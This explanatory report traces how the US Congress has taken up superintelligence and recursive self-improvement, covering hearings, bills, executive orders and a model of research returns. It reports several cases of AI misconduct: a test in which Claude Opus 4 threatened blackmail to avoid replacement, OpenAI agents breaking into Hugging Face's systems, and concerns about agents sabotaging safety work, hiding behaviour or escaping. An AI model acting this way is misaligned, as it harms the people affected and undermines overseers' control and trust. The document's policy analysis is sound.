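# Superintelligence and Recursive Self-Improvement in the United States Congress

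## What do "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" mean, and what can Congress do?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Both ideas are decades old, but for most of that time they interested mainly mathematicians, philosophers and a small circle of AI researchers. Since 2025, and especially since the summer of 2026, members of the United States Congress have held hearings about them, written letters to companies and drafted bills that would monitor, license, slow or forbid such systems. None of those bills had become law by early December 2026. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes office in January 2027.

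### Two meanings of one word

Researchers tend to treat superintelligence as the most advanced kind of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the common progression, from narrow systems built for single tasks, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), to machines that surpass people in every domain. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, so a system as good as a competent office worker at most desk work would arguably qualify. A superintelligence would have to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best lawyers at law, and so on through nearly every field.

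TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* defines superintelligence more loosely, as hypothetical AI that significantly exceeds human capabilities "in many ways". People could therefore disagree about whether a machine qualifies if it exceeds human capabilities in many ways but not essentially all. The bills in Congress also draw the line in different places.

President Trump gave the term a second meaning on September 29, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14434. The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes and older documents. For now, the new term has exactly the same scope as the old one. The law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*,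 gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A federal document about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary software, such as a spam filter, while a senator who proposes to ban superintelligence means something that does not exist yet. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target of one such proposal as a single type of AI.

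The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order does not settle whether the proposal will be public. On November 29, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported Trump's announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon require the term "super intelligence". A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could run into the First Amendment. The rest of this report uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense.

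### Three stages of automated research

Automated AI research means AI doing the coding, experiments or planning that go into building AI, with more or less human direction. The amount of direction matters because a claim at a hearing that AI is now improving itself could refer to any of three situations that call for different laws.

The mildest is assisted research, in which people do the work and AI speeds up parts of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, described the AI of March 2025 in these terms: it helped with writing code, analyzing papers and generating training data, and it struggled with longer or vaguer tasks. (How far the companies have moved since then is a matter of measurement, and of dispute.)

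Under directed automation, AI does most of the work and people decide what the work is for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a company has reached this point. Suppose the company had to either stop using AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in its software research or lay off half of its software engineers and researchers. If losing the agents would hurt productivity more, AI has automated most of the research. The test measures only output, so a company could pass it while humans still chose every research goal.

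The last stage is unaided self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, uses the abbreviation ASARA for systems that can do this by fully automating AI research.

The line between directed automation and unaided self-improvement is hard to enforce. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line that would bar any AI system from improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out what meaningful approval would be. An engineer who signs off a training plan that she has no time to read, or could not understand, has approved it in some sense, but she may not have directed anything. A statute that relied on the phrase "human approval" would have to specify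 whether such a sign-off is enough.

When AI agents automate a company's research, the main worry is that people will lose track of how their systems are developed, so that an agent could sabotage a safety experiment or use the company's computers for unauthorized work. Fast improvement adds the worry that governments would learn of a dangerous capability too late to respond. Clymer and colleagues set a separate, high threshold for this second danger. It is met by AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. By catastrophic they mean able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They say that AI may never cross this threshold, and they offer both of their thresholds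 as aids to discussion, not as automatic triggers for action.

### The feedback argument

The argument for expecting fast improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

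Each machine may well be able to design a better one, but the improvements could get smaller or take longer because the easy ones go first. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether the supply of research labor grows faster than the difficulty of research. Current versions of the argument measure this with a number, usually written *r*, for the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains *r* through software efficiency, meaning how well an algorithm uses the computing power spent on training. If doubling the research input doubles efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

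A simple model shows what *r* does. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, and let *S* grow as the *r*-th power of all the research effort so far. Now let AI do the research, so that the labor available at any moment is proportional to *S* itself. A line of calculus then gives the percentage rate at which *S* grows:

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

With *r* above 1 the exponent is positive, so better software means faster growth. With *r* below 1 it is negative and growth slows. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel and *S* doubles at a steady pace for ever. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

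| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 31 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 months |

When *r* is 2, each doubling of quality takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the last, but twice as much labor is available, so the time per doubling shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last and the available labor still only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long. The same self-improving AI reaches a 16-fold gain in two and a half years or in fifteen, depending on *r*, which nobody has measured well.

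If the top row continues, the doublings come so quickly that *S* becomes infinite after about 41 months. This is the potentially hyperbolic growth that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes for returns above one. No real quantity becomes infinite, which suggests that *r* must fall at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

The model also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that AI supplies all the research labor. Under assisted research, and to a lesser degree under directed automation, the number of people still limits progress, and it does not double when the quality of the software doubles. The model therefore describes only the last of the three stages, and does not yet apply to a company whose staff still run the research. The second assumption is that a shortage of computing power never slows progress. Eth and Davidson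 acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, but they find possible workarounds and conclude that a runaway loop could happen without any additional chips. Forethought instead treats computing power for experiments as an input to progress alongside labor, and holds it constant in its simulation.

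Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past algorithmic progress suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The Forum essay is much more skeptical and attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Forethought takes a position between the skeptics and those who expect extremely rapid and sustained gains, and it acknowledges that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence its results. The model is best used to show where the disagreement lies, mostly in *r* and chips, and is poorly suited to predicting dates.

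The argument matters to legislators even at modest speeds, because progress in software is hard to see from outside. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, observes that dependence on chips currently slows the race between companies and lets rivals estimate one another's progress from their stock of hardware. Fast gains from software alone would remove both checks. He suggests treating any AI that triples a company's pace of software progress as very dangerous. A company that had been halving its training needs every 12 months would then halve them every four, giving it eight times the effective computing power within a year. His early warning sign is a doubling of the pace, or three years' worth of progress in 18 months, at which point he would have the company pause unless strong protections were in place. He calls the note rough, and the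 numbers are his own judgment. To apply them, a regulator would need to measure the pace of software progress, and at present only the companies hold the data.

### From a letter to a law

Most of what members of Congress have done about these questions produces information or pressure without changing the law. At a hearing, a committee (a standing group of members responsible for a field such as commerce or the armed forces) calls witnesses, who make a statement and then answer each member's questions, usually for about five minutes. The majority party chooses the subject and most of the witnesses. A hearing has no binding legal effect, but a witness who knowingly lies to a committee commits a crime.

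Writing a letter takes even less effort. Any member can write to a company or an agency, set a deadline and publish the letter the same day, but the recipient has no legal duty to reply. A letter from a committee chair carries more weight because the chair can follow an unanswered letter with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. House rules let many chairs issue subpoenas alone, while Senate committees more often need a vote or the agreement of the senior member of the minority party. Enforcement is slow. The chamber can vote to hold the recipient in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. Chairs come from the majority party, so control of these tools changes hands in January. Either chamber can also set up a select committee on one subject, separate from the standing committees. A select committee usually investigates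 and makes recommendations, and it can send bills to the floor only if the chamber grants it that power.

Lawmaking often starts with a discussion draft, which is bill text that members publish for comment before formally introducing it. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan one from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. A single member can introduce a bill, which then has a number and a sponsor. The presiding officers refer it to committees according to subject. AI touches commerce, defense, the courts and science, so a House bill may go to several committees at once. The committee chairs decide whether it gets a vote, and most bills never do. Bills that have not become law when a Congress ends expire, and their sponsors have to start again. Every AI bill now pending will expire in early January 2027 unless it becomes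 law first.

A bill can pass the House with a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 senators. Certain tax and spending measures are exempt from this rule, but a licensing scheme for AI would very probably not qualify, so a party with a bare majority would need votes from the other party to pass one. Once both chambers have passed identical text, the president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

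Because a bill can fail at so many points, sponsors look for one that is going to pass anyway and try to attach their proposals to it. Their favorite is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. It regularly carries provisions with little connection to the military. It often reaches its final form in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress, when members who lost or are retiring still vote. Congress is in that session now. Leaders tend to use it to finish business that cannot wait, and a proposal that isn't attached to one of the large bills has little chance of floor time.

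### The testing center and its powers

Several of the proposals before Congress would rely on an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates the safety and capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate. The administration recently renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

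CAISI cannot compel companies to do anything. Leading developers voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details with the center. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

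CAISI's independence is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October report by The Information describing a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

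Agencies other than CAISI now have the strongest testing role. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists the agencies that must build the order's classified benchmark: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CAISI does play a part in the administration's wider framework for testing models before deployment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The federation objects that when one official holds both roles, nobody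 outside can catch a mistake. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* stresses that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance clearance. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had still not released the text.

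For recursive self-improvement, the timing of these tests may matter more than who runs them. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues warned that the American and British institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the systems developers use in their own research departments. The June order's 30-day pre-release window would also not apply if a company kept its best model in house and used it to work on the next one.

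## When did members of Congress begin to discuss superintelligence?

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked about superintelligence in November 2016, at the first hearing Congress devoted to AI, using terms borrowed from a film series and from Elon Musk. For most of the next nine years, witnesses brought the subject to Congress, and the members who took it up sat mainly on one Senate subcommittee. That changed in June 2025, when several House members from both parties asked about superintelligence and self-improving AI at a hearing about China.

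### Skynet at the first hearing

Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, 2016) gives his opening remarks in full. He discussed topics ranging from health care and self-driving cars to a forecast that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He also warned against ceding the lead to China or Russia, but he did not mention machines smarter than people.

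Cruz raised that subject later in the session. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that he invoked Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Musk was right to worry that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon".

The witnesses saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the systems of the day to "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific kinds of data. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said there was a lot of hype around general AI, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a small non-profit, thought general AI could be ten to a hundred years away and that questions people could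 already answer mattered more. (The near end of his range passed in November 2026.)

All of them nevertheless agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman called the hearing an important first opportunity for senators to understand what AI might do to the country and the world. But the panel mostly asked for money for basic research, and the senators seemed most interested in removing barriers to innovation. Neither CRA nor The Register mentions self-improving AI in its account.

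### Warnings from the witness table

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted a 2015 line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world.

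He also proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer. Copying itself does not improve a model, and recursive self-improvement played little part in the discussion. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to discussing human extinction. He told the witnesses to assume that a reckless wing of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would write.

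In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's senior academics, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. This time the witnesses raised superhuman AI themselves. Bengio said he had shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades, and asked for research into defenses against rogue systems. Russell warned that people might not keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Amodei put more weight on the danger that within two or three years AI could help many more people make biological weapons. Blumenthal took up these warnings, but much of the other questioning was about elections, privacy and the power of large companies.

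Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums between September and December 2023, where senators listened to executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg all came to the first one. A later forum had "doomsday scenarios" in its title, so the subject was on the agenda, but without public transcripts it is hard to say how senators received it. The policy roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 gives some idea. In it, they asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers.

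Blumenthal's subcommittee returned to the subject in September 2024, when it heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that insiders and the public differed most over AGI, which the companies treated as a serious goal. She included human extinction among the possible outcomes. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. Blumenthal was receptive, having said in his opening remarks that AI as smart as people was no longer science fiction.

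### Two races in one hearing

By the spring of 2025, competition with China dominated the discussion. Cruz, now chair of the full Commerce Committee, questioned Altman and other executives in May. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that Cruz asked whether the United States was still ahead and Altman replied that it was, with China not far behind.

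The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up the same theme the following month, at a hearing on June 25. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced that the hearing would examine how the country could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows much discussion of that topic. It also shows that five of the 14 members who spoke brought up AGI, superintelligence or AI that does its own research, which the notice had not mentioned. Three were Democrats (Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, Ritchie Torres of New York and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii) and two were Republicans (Neal Dunn of Florida and Nathaniel Moran of Texas).

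Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the *Matrix* films of the last humans fighting a rogue AI army. He called the army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He soon moved from the danger of AI escaping human control to the danger of China using AGI to "surveil and suppress us". These fears are somewhat at odds, since an AI that obeys Beijing has not escaped human control. He addressed both in his proposed AGI Safety Act, under which no AGI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. The bill would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to humans.

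Mark Beall separated the two fears for the committee. He had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in one race with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, with AI as a new tool in an existing rivalry. The other race was towards artificial superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems whoever built them.

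He therefore proposed different policies for each. For the ordinary race, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports, faster military adoption of AI and fewer bureaucratic barriers. For superintelligence, he asked Congress to create a classified program to test how likely AI systems were to escape control or serve as weapons. If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he would also open a narrow dialogue with China on limits both sides could verify.

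Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, spoke of "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center. He thought companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. He said it was necessary to win the race but also to get safety right. As an example, he described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Models from every major AI company behaved similarly in such tests. Clark stressed that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and had not seen the behavior in the real world.

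The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research group. He worried that Americans would agonize over what might go wrong while nobody in China was having the same discussion.

### Members' questions about control

Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably emerge as the superpower of the century and would set the rules for everyone else. He wanted an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project. Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but he agreed that the energy and computing power for the strongest systems should be in the United States. Torres did not ask whether the first country to build superintelligence would be able to control it.

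Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, with AGI as its precursor, and said that developers were still struggling to manage today's models, which invent facts and behave unpredictably. She asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. If so, winning the race would not remove the danger, and an accident in China would also threaten the United States. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

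Moran discussed recursive self-improvement in the most depth. He explained that programmers once wrote each rule, but a modern AI system effectively writes its own, and he understood that such systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. He asked Clark how the United States could best use automated research while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability. Clark wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research, and the government to work with American companies to study the risks. He said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries blackmail.

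Moran also asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall placed it at an AGI-level system that could take control of its own destiny and build its successors, which corresponds to unaided self-improvement. By that description, an American company could cross the line too, and Moran had just said he hoped American companies would harness automated research. Moran agreed that the line was critical and said the country had to win the race. Nobody asked whether the line also applied to American companies before the hearing ended a few minutes later.

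Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI at the extremes. Mahnken thought the world was very far from one. Beall listed areas in which the United States needed to know what it wanted, starting with nuclear stability and autonomous weapons. Moulton's time had run out when Beall got to superintelligence, which he said might be as far above people as people are above snails.

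Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many on the committee, but he worried that safety would slow progress. Clark answered that he saw no tradeoff so far, citing seat belts and airbags, which had helped to sell cars. When asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken said "Absolutely".

Later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether high-risk AI should face some mandatory check by an outside party, even one that only verified a company's own standards. On this question, Clark acknowledged a tradeoff, replying that it showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought it was too early for a mandate and wanted agreed tests first, ideally within a year. The administration's voluntary testing framework came about two months after that year was up.

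### What the witnesses left unsaid

The hearing pleasantly surprised observers who follow AI risk. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, said members had shown an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. It also noted that Congress still seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, though the Senate dropped that proposal the following week. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held.

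In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quoted Wildeford's verdict but criticized the witnesses much more harshly, Clark most of all. He credited Clark with saying many helpful things and raising safety early, but accused him of repeatedly pulling back. He also accused Anthropic of knowing that the situation was worse than the public realized and keeping quiet for strategic reasons.

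His best example is probably Clark's exchange with Dunn, who had read about the blackmail test and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because the companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. That is a reason to expect a warning, but only while the companies keep publishing, as Clark seemed to concede when he urged Congress to keep that culture alive. It doesn't make the behavior harmless. When Dunn asked about systems that act normally for months and then change, Clark said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for such hidden behavior, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

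thezvi also complained that Clark talked about jobs as if his own chief executive had never predicted that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The transcript mostly bears this out. Asked by Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, which workers were most at risk, Clark said that AI predominantly made people more productive and that there would be "other impacts" later. Tokuda then raised the possible loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs, along with Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue. Clark told her that Congress should be ready for that conversation in three or four years, although he had told the same committee that morning to expect transformative AI within about 18 months.

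Clark had reasons to be careful, as thezvi acknowledged. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest, given that some of its senior people had worked in the Biden administration and in philanthropy. Focusing on human extinction might have confirmed her suspicions and alienated the rest of the committee. But a member who relied on Clark alone could have left thinking that testing had the problem largely under control.

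Congress was partly responsible for the silence. Tokuda asked about losing control only after two other questions, and Moulton's time ran out just as Beall reached superintelligence, so the most direct questions of the morning got no proper answer at the hearing. Krishnamoorthi's bill would require ensuring that AGI shares human values, but no witness told him that, as thezvi put it, nobody knows how to do this.

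Members also took different lessons from the 2025 hearing. Carson, an Indiana Democrat who had attended it, said when opening another session of the same committee in 2026 that it had made clear how high the stakes of the AI competition with China were.

### The intelligence explosion by name

On September 17, 2025, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the future of AI. The committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) records a fuller discussion of self-improvement than in June, although only six members were present. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, began his questions by reading aloud I. J. Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion. He then asked for recent examples of AI improving itself.

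Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave him two examples. Engineers at the AI companies already joked that they no longer wrote code and only prodded the AI to fix its bugs. Google's AlphaEvolve had devised new algorithms and improved on a mathematical result that had stood for decades. The first example is assisted research, perhaps moving toward directed automation. The second is more interesting because better algorithms help produce better AI, but people at Google chose the problems. Hammond spoke only of "glimmers" of a feedback loop. He expected a jump in capabilities if AI became better at AI research than the best humans, but acknowledged that shortages of computing power, data or energy might still hold progress back.

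Burlison entered an article on AlphaEvolve into the record. He argued that machines such as tractors had taken most people off the farm without ending work, and that AI would likewise increase what each person could do. He did not try to reconcile this with Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, asked Hammond about the singularity, a term for the point beyond which nobody can predict what technology will do. Hammond explained that, in a narrower sense, it means the moment when AI can build its own successors. Mace said that Musk expected it as early as 2026. Hammond called that aggressive and expected something like it within the decade, leaning towards 2029. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond, and nobody corrected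 him. McGuire then asked how superintelligence might help solve the energy problem.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, was much more doubtful. She thought the singularity was still rather hypothetical, and said people like her were skeptical of AGI and of existential threats for the foreseeable future because too little was known. She wanted Congress to deal with fraud, bias and lost jobs, and the two Democrats present mostly discussed those subjects.

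### From Skynet to AGI in the defense act

Part of the change between 2016 and 2025 was in the vocabulary members used. In 2016, Cruz had only a film and a metaphor to draw on. By 2025, members could ask about automated research, red lines and independent AI actors, although they still used the terms loosely. Krishnamoorthi included autonomy in the definition of AGI, and Mace treated AGI and the singularity as much the same thing.

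The witnesses in 2016 were computer scientists and engineers from a university, NASA, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the six people who testified at the two House hearings in 2025 did technical AI research for a living. They were experts in defense, economics, sociology, trade and lobbying, and Clark represented a laboratory but did not run its experiments. Members heard clearer arguments for a feedback loop than Cruz had, but from people who mostly knew about it secondhand.

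Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley had continued to raise the subject in the Senate, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill on testing advanced AI. The House members who joined them were a scattered group, and few held posts that would let them advance legislation. Members of both parties asked about superintelligence and self-improvement in June, but the three who did so in September were all Republicans.

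The only law from this period is the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, and how far rival countries have advanced. It must also work out how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's, and how to limit their risks.

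The committee advises one department on that department's use of such systems and has no authority over the companies that might build them, so it is closer to Beall's first race than to his second. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, a few weeks after the new majorities take office.

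## Why did the concern spread in 2026?

The concern spread because members of Congress could point to real events. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at finding security holes that the company gave it only to selected customers. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 8 a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, and dozens of members called for urgent action within days. The April and July events mainly concerned computer security and the control of AI agents. Coxon was protesting a race to build self-improving systems, but much of the response left that out.

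### Mythos and the April roundtable

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was writing letters about advanced AI before these events. On March 3, he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to stress the importance of the Pentagon's new AI Futures Steering Committee to competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

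On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" flaws, security holes unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld many of the details.

Nine days later two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint roundtable on AI and American power. Eric Burlison, one of the two chairmen, talked about growth in his opening remarks and urged leaders to embrace AI (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026). He had read I. J. Good's passage on the intelligence explosion aloud at the hearing in September 2025. At the roundtable, AP reported, he compared one panelist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract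 AI firms.

Other members were more worried, and several brought up Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also wanted the government to invest heavily in safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". His second remark weakens the first, since it is hard to rule out catastrophe from models that nobody understands well.

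Maxwell Frost of Florida, a ranking Democrat at the session and the youngest member of Congress, had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place, and he pictured the house on fire ten years later. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a different loss of control, in which a model might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a conclusion about what was moral. AP's account of the session includes no question about AI that improves itself.

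Most committees treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem. The House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on the model in May, as Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan by July 1 to coordinate the response to hacking that uses frontier AI. In June Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to protect the banks, according to the committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026).

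### Sanders and the scientists

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, addressed human extinction directly. On the evening of Wednesday, April 29, he chaired a 75-minute public panel at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI, which he convened himself outside the committee system. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Two of the four speakers joined online from China, where it was already April 30, so *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives that date.

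The speakers based in North America were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The two based in China were Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national committee of experts on AI governance.

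Sanders told the audience there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. However, Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard such warnings in 2023 and 2024, and Sanders himself quoted remarks that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, had made in the Senate a few days earlier.

In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Krueger came closest to describing recursive self-improvement. He said the leading companies already used AI to write almost all of their code and were now trying to automate the research that produces more advanced AI. He said they hoped to build AI vastly smarter than people within a couple of years, though he thought it might take about five. Sanders did not ask how automated research would work or how anyone outside a company would notice it. He jokingly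 asked Tegmark to explain why Krueger was "frightening us unnecessarily".

Tegmark put the risk of civilization ending at well above 20 percent if companies continued without regulation. He also described what was apparently the blackmail test that Jack Clark of Anthropic had described to the House in 2025, but left out Clark's caveat that the situation was artificial.

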